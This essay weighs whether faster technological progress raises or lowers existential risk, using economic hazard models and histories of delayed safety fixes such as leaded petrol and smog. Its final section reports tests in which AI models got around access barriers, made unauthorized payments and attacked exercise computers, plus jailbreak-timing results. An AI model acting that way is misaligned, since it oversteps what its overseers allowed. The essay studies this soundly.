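The argument so far depends on the assumption that society will eventually become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second mechanism gives a reason to expect this. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Existential risk could then follow a Kuznets curve, rising and later falling as a society gets richer, as some economists think pollution does.

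The paper's hazard function is:

δ_t = δ̄ × A_t^α × x_t^β

- δ_t is the hazard rate at time t, and δ̄ is a constant that sets its overall level.
- A_t is the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume.
- x_t is the share of that potential consumption, between 0 and 1, that society keeps. It gives up the rest for safety, through spending or through bans on risky products.
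- α is the percentage by which the hazard rises when technology advances by 1% and x stays the same.
- β is the percentage by which the hazard falls when society cuts x by 1%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive and that β is greater than both α and 1. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. So a society that doubled its technology and put all the extra output into safety would halve x, and its hazard would fall by half.

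An imaginary planner chooses x at each moment to maximize people's expected wellbeing, giving less weight to later years. The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1.5, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of one more dollar to roughly a third of what it was. If γ is above 1, the planner eventually cuts x fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain in the end, because the hazard falls too slowly or not at all.

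In the paper's simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2049. The chance of survival from today onward is about 65%. The planner gives up no consumption for safety until the peak, then gives up a great deal. The lack of any earlier sacrifice is described in the paper as potentially unappealing, and adjusting the function can remove it. With the simulation's values, the paper's long-run formulas give growth of 2% a year in potential consumption but only 0.8% in actual consumption, and the hazard halves about every 170 years. This decline is far too slow to help with a technology whose abilities change within months, unless AI also makes people richer much faster than in the simulation.

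The benefit of speed is also small in this simulation. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, pausing technological progress for ten years at today's hazard would lower that chance by about as much. A ten-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if people used it to cut the remaining total hazard by more than about 2%.

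### When speed itself is dangerous

*State vs. step risk*, an online reference entry, credits Bostrom with distinguishing the risk of being in a state from the risk of moving to a new one. Nuclear arsenals are a state risk, since the danger accumulates for as long as they exist. Switching on an AI system that might escape control is mostly a step risk, or transition risk. To allow for it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of progress to the hazard function:

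δ_t = δ̄ × A_t^α × Ȧ_t^ζ × x_t^β

The new exponent, ζ, measures how strongly the yearly hazard responds to speed. If policy stays fixed, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves how long it lasts, so the total hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). When ζ is 1, the two effects cancel, and the chance of survival in the example stays at 55% at any speed. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed raises the hazard from 2% to 8% a year for 15 years, and the chance of survival falls to about 30%, or 29% if the risk compounds once a year.

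Real technology probably carries both kinds of risk. The safest speed can then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage from the December 2025 text quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary. 2PM concludes that slowing down usually increases the total danger. This doesn't follow, because the safest speed could be above zero and still be slower than the present one.

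If the 2% hazard consists of 1.6% state risk and 0.4% transition risk, with ζ = 2, the safest course is to go twice as fast, which raises the chance of survival from 55% to 62%. If the two percentages are swapped, the safest course is to go half as fast, which also raises it to 62%, whereas going twice as fast lowers it to 36%. The safest speed therefore depends on how the hazard divides between state risk and transition risk, which nobody has measured for AI.

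These results change a great deal when a good planner sets policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once the planner is already spending on safety, a brief acceleration raises total risk only if ζ exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1). With α = 1, β = 4 and γ = 1.5, which satisfy the paper's condition for survival when ζ is 2, this threshold is 9, so doubling the speed lowers total risk. If the planner's valuation of the future doesn't change, the chance of survival in the original example rises from 55% to about 70%, whereas with fixed policy it fell to 30%.

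The planner achieves this by giving up more than a quarter of society's consumption as soon as the speed doubles. With β at 4, this limits the rise in the yearly hazard to about 17%, when it would otherwise quadruple. A government that increased its safety budget by a few percent would get a result much closer to the 30%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their formula makes speed look better than it is, because it assumes one safety measure can cover any number of experiments at once. That assumption is realistic for testing wastewater to detect pandemics, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs. AI safety involves both kinds of measure, since a company can use one monitoring system for many models but has to test each new model separately.

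### A queue of unsolved hazards

A hypothetical queue illustrates what could make ζ large or small. If r new hazards arrive each year and each takes L years to fix, r × L hazards are unsolved at any time. With six new hazards a year and two years to fix each, 12 are unsolved. If faster progress quadruples r to 24 and L does not fall, 48 are unsolved.

Suppose hazards arrive four times as fast, but each still stays unsolved for two years. Four times as many are then unsolved at once, so if each carries the same small yearly chance of catastrophe, the yearly risk also quadruples. But society gets through the whole series of hazards in a quarter of the time, so the total risk stays the same. This is the case where ζ equals 1.

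In the queue model, faster development lowers the total risk only if fixes also get faster. If L fell to six months, only 12 hazards would be unsolved and the danger would end sooner. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 reduces exposure. In this model, that is true only if the safety work for each step also gets faster, which the article overlooks.

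L could also rise. If engineers can fix at most 12 hazards a year and 24 arrive, the backlog grows by 12 every year and each new hazard takes longer to fix than the last. Unsolved hazards can also combine, as when a faulty monitoring system is used to oversee a deceptive model. Twelve hazards make 66 pairs and 48 make 1,128, about 17 times as many. If catastrophes result from pairs of hazards, the yearly risk grows roughly with the square of the speed, the case where ζ equals 2.

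### When nobody is planning

The optimistic results with policy depend on a planner who correctly balances consumption against safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that the real response to existential risk is far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still think that, at least where the danger comes from the state of technology, a slowdown would reduce total risk only if policy failed badly and for a long time.

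They also give an example in which policy doesn't respond to technology. The hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as 1/(1 + t)², perhaps because safety institutions mature at a fixed pace. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Safety improves at the same rate in both cases, so the difference in survival is due entirely to faster technology growth.

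Competition is a likely cause of policy failure in AI. A commenter discussing Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, also titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Countries can't rely on the Kuznets curve here, because a rich country that fears its rival may spend its extra wealth on competing.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In the model, once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each improve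 outcomes in some circumstances. These results support some of the measures that a planner would take, but give no reason to expect that wealth will automatically lead to them.

### How much risk is growth worth?

*The AI Dilemma* (2023), by Charles Jones, another Stanford economist, asks how much existential risk people should accept in return for growth. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the paper's model, each proportional improvement in technology carries the same risk however fast it comes, so the total risk depends only on where progress stops. When γ is above 1, it is best to stop at some finite level of technology. According to Faster, please!, the paper finds that even infinite wealth might not justify the danger, with an important exception if AI helps people live longer.

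A rough calculation shows why. Suppose people value a year of life at four times a year's consumption, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for today. Suppose also that AI offers a single gamble between extinction and unlimited wealth, and that people consider only their own lives. With γ at 1.5, the highest risk of extinction they should accept is about 33%. It falls to 20% when γ is 2 and 11% when γ is 3, because more wealth can add only a limited amount to the value of a life. With γ at 1, enough wealth would justify the gamble however bad the odds. The value of a longer life isn't limited in the same way. If AI doubled people's remaining years and left their consumption unchanged, they should accept a risk of up to 50%, provided they valued later years as much as earlier ones.

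These are high ceilings, and would be much lower for anyone who also counted future generations. They also do not show whether people could get the same benefits at less risk by working on safety first. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile in most of its scenarios, even with no weight on future generations.

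*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares futures in which AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and then either serves people well or harms them, including by causing extinction. It similarly concludes that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction. The planner might also refuse to build such an AI if the risk couldn't be brought to zero, but this refusal depends on a limit to how much wellbeing people can get from consumption. Without that limit, large enough gains can outweigh the risk, though the planner would still pay a great deal to lower it.

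Growiec and Prettner assume that a takeover would be irreversible and that alignment has to work on the first critical attempt, a premise that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. On the other hand, Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the danger.

These papers are less opposed than their conclusions about speed suggest. When γ is above 1, extra consumption is worth less and less, so Jones's planner stops and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner gives up a lot of consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technology, because growth lowers risk partly by bringing forward the day "when regulation is severe". Accelerationists who want both rapid growth and light regulation therefore get little support from these papers.

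### Clancy's test with forecasts

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, an economist at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses a model of this kind to weigh the gains in income and health from faster science against the danger that it will let more people engineer deadly viruses. He takes his risk forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated existential risks. About half were specialists, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records on short-term questions.

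If engineered pandemics cause extra deaths but not extinction, science remains worthwhile as long as they add less than roughly 0.13% to 0.15% to yearly mortality. The specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts are both well below that. If extinction is possible, the answer depends on which group is right and how much the distant future matters. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of 0.02286%, about 140 times the superforecasters' 0.00016%. On the specialists' figure, faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. On the superforecasters' figure, the threshold is 20,000 to 100,000 years.

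In Clancy's main model, the dangerous period ends only when something outside ordinary science, such as transformative AI, changes the world, so faster science starts the danger earlier without ending it earlier. He calculates that a programme that speeds up science by a year would also have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2% to reduce the overall risk. For comparison, he estimates that a year of science cuts ordinary mortality by about 0.26%.

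Clancy also considers the possibility that science itself will end the danger, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner hope. US funding for infectious disease research rose sharply in response to AIDS and again in anticipation of bioterrorism, and researchers ran more clinical trials on Covid-19 than its likely death toll would have predicted. The specialists' forecasts also follow a Kuznets curve, with the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity rising from 0.18% before 2030 to 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, then falling to 0.13%. The superforecasters expect only a slight fall. Clancy notes that nobody knows how much of this decline the forecasters attribute to science. The research responses he cites also came after a crisis or a clear warning.

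He leaves AI risk out partly because companies, not universities, drive progress in AI. His numbers therefore don't apply to AI. But the exercise shows how much a conclusion about speed can depend on a small probability that nobody can check.

### The mix of technologies

The assumption about γ has much better evidence than the others. Economists have estimated γ from how people save, work and take risks, although not from choices about human extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make their graph clear, and took the present hazard of 0.1% from a figure in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. There is no data on ζ for AI. State risk fits a dangerous model that anyone can download, since the danger lasts until defences improve, while transition risk better fits the first system that could escape human control.

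The assumption that all technologies speed up together fits AI worst. An AI company that trains its models faster does not automatically speed up the work of regulators, hospitals or even its own safety researchers. When the mix of technologies can change, it may matter more than the overall speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding or slowing all research.

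This is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose the period with a 2% yearly hazard ends when a fix arrives in year 30. Bringing only the fix forward to year 15 raises the chance of survival from 55% to 74%, as much as doubling the speed of everything did. Doubling the yearly hazard while the fix still takes 30 years lowers the chance of survival from 55% to 30%.

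Protective technologies are hard to tell apart from dangerous ones. Clancy quotes von Neumann, who wrote that any separation of useful from harmful subjects would probably dissolve within a decade, and that military secrecy lasts perhaps half that long. In AI, for example, training with human feedback made language models both less harmful and more commercially useful, which encouraged companies to build more of them. Clancy replies that even a separation of several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close. A five-year lead would do little against a danger that lasts for centuries, but it could be enough to prepare a particular defence before the system that makes it necessary is built.

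## How long fixes took for earlier technologies

Solutionists usually cite history as evidence that fixes arrive in time. Dating the examples makes this claim easier to test. The relevant lag is the number of years between people recognising a harm and an effective fix coming into wide use.

| Case | Technology spread | Harm recognised | Fix in wide use | Harm in between | Who forced the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
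| Electrical fires | 1880s | Early 1890s | By 1923 | Burned buildings and deaths, with no reliable total | Fire insurers |
| Los Angeles smog | 1910s–1920s | 1943 | 1975–1981 | Over 30 years of polluted air | California and federal law |
| Airliner crashes | 1920s–1930s | From the first crashes | Gradually, over decades | Tens of thousands of deaths | Governments, after investigations |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1924–1925 | From 1975 in the US, 2021 worldwide | Lead poisoning across whole populations | Regulators and courts |
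| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1930s | 1974 | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere | Thousands of extra skin cancers | International treaty |
| Antibiotic resistance | 1940s | 1940s | None yet | Over a million deaths a year by 2019 | Governments, in part |
| Greenhouse gases | 1800s | 1897 in theory, 1990 officially | None yet | About 1.4 °C of warming so far | Governments, in part |
| Year 2000 bug | 1960s | Early 1990s | 1999 | Scattered errors | A fixed deadline |
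| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1974 | 1976 | None known | The researchers themselves |

Several of these dates are matters of judgment. The fix in Los Angeles took 32 years counting from the complaints of 1943, but 52 counting from 1923, when a medical journal published a warning about car exhaust.

### Electrical fires and Underwriters' Laboratories

Many people welcomed electric light as a protection against fire, because it replaced candles and oil lamps. But according to Crawford, insurers began to suffer heavy losses in buildings they had thought safe, and some suspected arson. By the early 1890s, about a decade after Edison's first central power station opened, they had traced the fires to faulty products and installations, such as exposed wiring.

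At the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, fires kept breaking out in the cheap jute that covered the Palace of Electricity, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. Insurers brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the installations. The fair ended without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Merrill then opened a laboratory with $350 worth of equipment and signed his first test report in March 1894, according to Brady's *129 Years*. The laboratory became Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), which the fire insurance companies sponsored.

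UL's engineers bent and stretched wires, and put them in water to see whether current leaked. They also tested for misuse, such as boys pushing small objects into a machine. One company planned to sell a toaster for ten cents. When the engineers stood it on a pine board, it was in flames within six minutes. UL bought goods on the open market and inspected hundreds of factories, rather than relying on the samples that manufacturers sent in. Buyers would pay more for a product with the UL label, which gave manufacturers a reason to pay for the tests.

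By 1923, about 30 years after the diagnosis, UL had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance and was labelling over half a billion items a year. UL (2019) attributes disasters of the early 1900s, including the Iroquois Theatre fire in Chicago, partly to a poor understanding of what caused electrical fires. The theatre fire killed about 600 people in 1903, nine years after Merrill's first report.

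Crawford's figures measure how much UL tested, not how many fires it prevented. He points out that arson now starts more fires than either electronics or appliances. That is good evidence that someone solved the problem, but building codes, circuit breakers and trained electricians also helped.

### Los Angeles smog and the catalytic converter

In 1943, people in Los Angeles complained of a haze that made them weep, sneeze and cough. Working out the cause took about a decade. Officials first suspected factories, but in the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that sunlight was turning fumes from cars and oil refineries into ozone.

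A fix for the cars appeared soon afterwards. Crawford recounts that in 1954 the engineer Eugene Houdry demonstrated a small box of ceramic rods, coated with platinum and aluminium, that turned combustible gases into carbon dioxide and water. Houdry's earlier catalysts for refining oil had helped create the problem. He told his audience that "we can get rid of this menace if we want to". Catalytic converters became standard equipment 21 years later.

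Part of the delay was technical. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, as the Oxford Lead Symposium explains in a history of leaded petrol, and nearly all American petrol contained lead. But the car companies also had little reason to hurry. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the largest ones of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting this. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then required 90% cuts in two of the main pollutants by the 1975 model year, although regulators later postponed the full cuts.

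Engineers had already captured the vapours that leaked from the crankcase and the fuel system, each of which produced about a fifth of a car's hydrocarbon emissions. General Motors also tried steam cars, but they took minutes to warm up and got less than about 10 miles to the gallon. The converter worked better once researchers had found metals that survived the heat and contaminants in exhaust. The 1975 version removed hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, which need oxygen to burn off, but not nitrogen oxides, which break down best when oxygen is scarce. From 1981, three-way converters dealt with all three pollutants. A sensor measured the oxygen in the exhaust, and a computer adjusted the fuel to keep the mixture in the narrow range where both kinds of reaction work.

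Crawford reports that by the early 1980s, hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions were 96% below 1960s levels, and nitrogen oxide emissions were 76% below. These percentages match the reductions that the 1981 federal limits required of new cars, relative to uncontrolled cars. The average car on the road stayed dirtier until drivers replaced their old cars. Ozone in Los Angeles has fallen since the late 1960s even though population and traffic have grown, but the city still has some of the worst ozone in the United States.

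### Airliners

Aviation has unusually good records, because airlines count their passengers and governments investigate nearly every fatal crash. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide faced a risk of one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, halving roughly every nine years. The number of deaths also fell, even though passenger numbers grew several times over.

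Air travel became safer as investigators found the cause of one kind of crash after another and regulators made airlines install the remedy. In the 1960s, for example, pilots were flying working aircraft into mountains they could not see. Engineers developed an alarm that used a downward-facing radar, and after a crash near Washington killed 92 people in December 1974, US regulators required it on large airliners. The radar did not scan the ground ahead, so the alarm gave little warning of a steep slope. In 1995, the alarm went off about 12 seconds before an American Airlines jet hit a mountain in Colombia, killing 159 people. Later versions added a map of the terrain.

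This is how Shah expects AI developers to learn from smaller failures, and it has worked in aviation for decades. But even a mature system can be too slow. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and investigators soon suspected software that had pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. While Boeing worked on a fix, airlines kept flying the aircraft with new instructions for pilots. Five months later the same software contributed to a second crash, which killed 157 people. Regulators then grounded the model, for 20 months in the United States.

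### Leaded petrol

In 1921, researchers discovered that tetraethyl lead stops petrol from igniting too early in high-compression engines. Its makers sold it as "Ethyl", because the public associated lead with poison. The Oxford Lead Symposium counts more than 300 acute poisonings, some of them fatal, in the factories that produced it. The US Surgeon General called a conference in 1925, where many experts warned about the likely effects on public health, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

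According to a chapter on leaded petrol in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of histories of hazards, an alcohol additive was available that worked as well as lead and that experts judged to be cleaner. The American industry chose lead anyway and exported it to the rest of the world. Kovarik (2005) writes in *ETHYL* that the industry ignored early warnings and that, as leaded petrol became more profitable, money went to scientists willing to support it. Between 1930 and 1976, 90% of American petrol contained lead.

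For decades, almost nobody outside the industry studied the effects of leaded petrol. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people's bodies contained hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution, a level the industry had called normal. By the mid-1970s, leaded petrol was putting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in both the United States and Europe.

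The catalytic converter helped end the use of lead in petrol, because cars that had one needed unleaded fuel. The US Environmental Protection Agency worried that somebody would invent a converter that tolerated lead, so it also ordered a reduction in lead on health grounds. The industry fought the order in court and lost. *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in World Health Statistics Quarterly, reports that from 1976, Americans' average blood lead closely tracked the decline in the use of lead in petrol. Other countries followed slowly, and Algeria, the last to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

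The fix took about 50 years to begin in the United States and 96 years to reach everyone, even though a substitute existed from the start. Solutionists are right that the problem was solvable. The delay came from companies that profited from lead and from governments that let those companies do the research.

### Antibiotic resistance and greenhouse gases

Antibiotics differ from the other slow fixes because bacteria adapt to each new drug. In 1940, before doctors widely used penicillin, chemists at Oxford reported that some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys it. Alexander Fleming, who discovered the drug, warned in 1945 that doses too small to kill bacteria could breed resistant ones. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Chemists responded with methicillin, which went on sale in 1959, but by 1961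 British researchers had found bacteria that resisted it too.

People could at least have slowed the spread of antibiotic resistance. A British government committee recommended limits on antibiotics in animal feed in 1969, but the European Union did not end their use to speed up animals' growth until 2006. In 2022, an international research project estimated that resistant infections had directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Antibiotics still save many more people than that, so they pass Crawford's test of whether the new problem is better to have than the old one. But nobody has found a lasting fix for resistance in 80 years.

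For greenhouse gases, a fairer starting point than the first warning is 1990, when United Nations experts urged governments to act at once. The European Environment Agency dates the first scientifically credible warning to 1897, but few people then saw warming as a danger. Bottollier-Depois (2022), in *Never too late for 'transformational' climate action*, notes that emissions have increased ever since 1990. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes that year to about 38 billion in 2025.

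The cost of solar power has fallen by about 90% since 2010, which solutionists can cite as evidence that a fix for climate change is arriving. This engineering achievement may still limit the damage, but the carbon dioxide already emitted will keep the planet warmer for centuries.

The fix for chemicals that damaged the ozone layer followed a similar pattern but took less time. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first warning about chlorofluorocarbons, then common in fridges and spray cans, to 1974. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, and rich countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996. It helped that only a few companies made them and that those companies could sell substitutes. Even so, the agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the next half-century, and United Nations scientists don't expect the ozone over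 Antarctica to recover until about 2066.

### Protection before the harm

The year 2000 bug is a rare case of a worldwide repair that met its deadline. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would have read 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s, companies and governments checked and rewrote their software. The research firm Gartner estimated the cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. Few serious failures followed, but one hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

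That error shows the bug was real, but not that it would have caused the collapse some people predicted. Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and also had few serious problems. They may have benefited from repairs software companies made elsewhere, and they could fix some systems after those failed. The European Environment Agency considered the bug a possible false alarm to study in future, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Some of the money probably prevented harm, and some probably went on systems that would have been fine. Unlike AI developers, the engineers knew exactly what was wrong and on what date it would matter.

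Molecular biologists acted even earlier. In 1974, soon after they learned to move genes between organisms, some of them feared that the technique could create dangerous pathogens and asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments. In February 1975, they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on levels of risk, with safety procedures for each. For some experiments, they also planned to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health based its guidelines on their recommendations.

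Crawford uses Asilomar as evidence that people have become more proactive about safety. It is good evidence that researchers can act before anyone gets hurt, but weaker evidence that they averted a disaster. Later experiments suggested that most of the work was less dangerous than researchers had feared, and the institutes began to relax the rules within a few years. Asilomar also depended on a pause, which solutionists tend to resist. The pause caused little disruption because few laboratories used the technique and nobody was yet selling products made with it.

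### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon made the best-known bet on human ingenuity. Ehrlich expected population growth to make raw materials scarcer, while Simon expected people to find more of them, or substitutes. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the $1,000 basket cost more in 1990 after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five prices fell after inflation. The basket lost more than half its value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

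The starting year also favored Simon, because metals were expensive in 1980. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet in 2010 for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about six times out of ten. In 2020, Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy priced the metals in hours of work instead of dollars and found that Simon would have won most of the decades, because wages have grown faster than prices in general.

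Either way, the bet is weak evidence about dangerous technology. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives buyers a reason to use less or look for a substitute. No such price rises when an AI system becomes less safe. In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet on trends such as global temperature and the area of tropical forest. He declined, saying he would bet on direct measures of human welfare.

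### How the cases were chosen

Anyone can make fixes look fast or slow by choosing the cases. Crawford says he wants to celebrate neglected work on safety, so he picks problems that people solved. In *Why does technology create new problems for each one it solves?* (The Guardian, 2025), the physicist Mark Buchanan instead lists overfishing, non-stick chemicals and microplastics.

The European Environment Agency's choice of cases favours long delays. All 14 in the 2001 volume were "false negatives", in which somebody gave an early warning and nobody acted on it. For the second volume, the editors took advice from the agency's scientific committee and an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. They recruited authors who were already heavily involved in each subject, and who therefore had expert knowledge but little distance from it. Herbert Needleman, for example, co-wrote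 the chapter on lead after his own research had helped to show that lead harms children. According to slides from CHE (2013), an environmental health network, the authors had to identify the "first plausible early warning". This lengthens the measured delays, because correct warnings are much easier to tell from wrong ones in hindsight.

Many of the delays would still be long on a stricter count. Japanese officials identified mercury poisoning at Minamata in 1956 and attributed it to waste from a factory, but the factory kept using the process responsible until 1968. By 1961, experiments had shown that the pesticide DBCP shrank rodents' testicles. American regulators approved it as a fumigant in 1964, and in 1977 workers who made it noticed that they could not father children. The European Environment Agency concludes that a lack of political will seems to have mattered more in these histories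 than a lack of reliable information. The response to vinyl chloride, also described in the second volume, was faster. Once researchers published evidence that it caused a rare liver cancer, chemical companies funded tests and complied with much lower exposure limits, although they had hidden earlier warnings.

Critics of precaution say that regulators also act against dangers that don't exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged examples and accepted only four as false alarms, including the American campaign against swine flu in 1976. About a third were real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. Their test was demanding, since a case counted only if regulators had acted and scientists were at least 67% confident that the original danger was absent. Unsettled cases may still turn out to be false alarms. One was the suspected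 link between mobile phones and brain cancer, and a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link in 2024.

In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the 2001 volume, Maynard argues that if regulators reject a drug because of a worrying laboratory result, nobody learns whether it would have hurt anyone. He concludes that the book can't show how often regulators get things right. Crawford's examples have the same limitation in reverse. To estimate how often fixes arrive in time, researchers would need a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out, and even that list would leave out any danger that had killed everyone.

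### Which conditions hold for AI

Hand-picked cases can still suggest what makes a fix come sooner. Electrical fires, smog and air crashes did harm that people could see and recover from. The problems also stayed the same while engineers worked on them, and insurers or governments forced companies to act. Each of the slow cases lacked at least one of these conditions.

Some AI failures, such as self-driving car crashes, are as easy to see as a building fire. Crawford cites a study, partly by Waymo's own staff, in which the company's self-driving cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Engineers achieved this before the cars were common, which is strong evidence for his view that people now work on safety earlier. But harm from a deceptive system could be more like harm from lead, which lowered children's intelligence for decades without any single event that a parent could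 point to. If people lost control of AI altogether, they might see the harm clearly but be unable to recover.

AI also changes much faster than the earlier technologies. A wire that passed UL's tests in 1894 would have passed the same tests in 1923. Houdry's converter and the one car makers installed 21 years later burned off much the same gases. AI developers replace their models within months, and people who misuse the models look for ways around each new safeguard, as bacteria evolve resistance to each new drug. Software fixes can spread much faster than car parts, so AI developers may not need the 21 years the converter took. But five months was not enough for Boeing to finish a software fix for a known fault in one aircraft model.

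Outside pressure on AI developers is growing but uneven. The European Union passed a law in 2024 that requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. But in late 2025, the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. Fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories because they were already paying for fire damage, and an insurer that excludes AI claims has no such reason to pay for tests. Insurance also couldn't cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

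Crawford calls the outside organizations that test AI models "the Underwriters' Laboratories of AI". They do similar work, but UL could buy any toaster in a shop and knew what harm a dangerous one would do. Outside testers can buy access to an AI model after its release, but they need the developer's consent to examine it before release.

A law can require safety testing without establishing how to do it. In 1937, a liquid medicine that its maker had not tested for safety killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to test new drugs before selling them. The law did not specify how many animals to use, which species to test, or how long the tests should last. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration spent about two decades working that out and published their guidelines in 1959.

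## Experiments on whether safety methods hold up as models improve

A safety method that works on one AI model may fail on the next, so the most useful experiments repeat a measurement on models of different ability.

### How often newer models break rules

The best recent evidence for optimism is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September. It compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when breaking a rule would help finish a task. In one test, a model doing office work runs into a barrier, such as being denied access, and is supposed to respect it. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. In another test, the models used email, web browsers and sales software under ambiguous instructions. Sol caused a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, compared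 with 3.4% for Astra.

After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI added a test based on extremely difficult hacking exercises. The models had no permission to attack the computers running the exercises, but OpenAI planted a tempting shortcut in them. Sol attacked those computers in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

These are large improvements for one generation, although OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself. It built some of them, including the one with barriers, after Astra's training finished, so Astra could not have been trained on them. The company also warns that the hacking test covers only two planted targets and gives limited evidence about other tasks.

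The same document suggests that greater capability alone did not produce the improvement. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol scored highest on a test of clinicians' questions, but in the office tests Terra caused harmful outcomes in 13.5% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol and 19.7% for Luna. Sol also did worst on unauthorized payments. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but Astra's much better results followed changes to its training data and to how OpenAI graded its behaviour.

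A much simpler fix also helped. When OpenAI gave Sol a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, its rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. The same policy reduced Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

### How long safeguards hold out

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide help its developer trained it to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has specialists attack models' safeguards and records how long they take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The specialists needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for the first system that worked across many requests for help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to find one for the second.

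The institute estimated at the time that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about 1.7 times in half a year. By that comparison, safety was growing much faster than capabilities. But keeping pace with capabilities is a poor standard here, because seven hours is less than a day's work for someone planning a biological attack. The institute does expect a novice to need far longer than its specialists. The comparison also rests on only two systems, and the first was broken by an attack that was already public.

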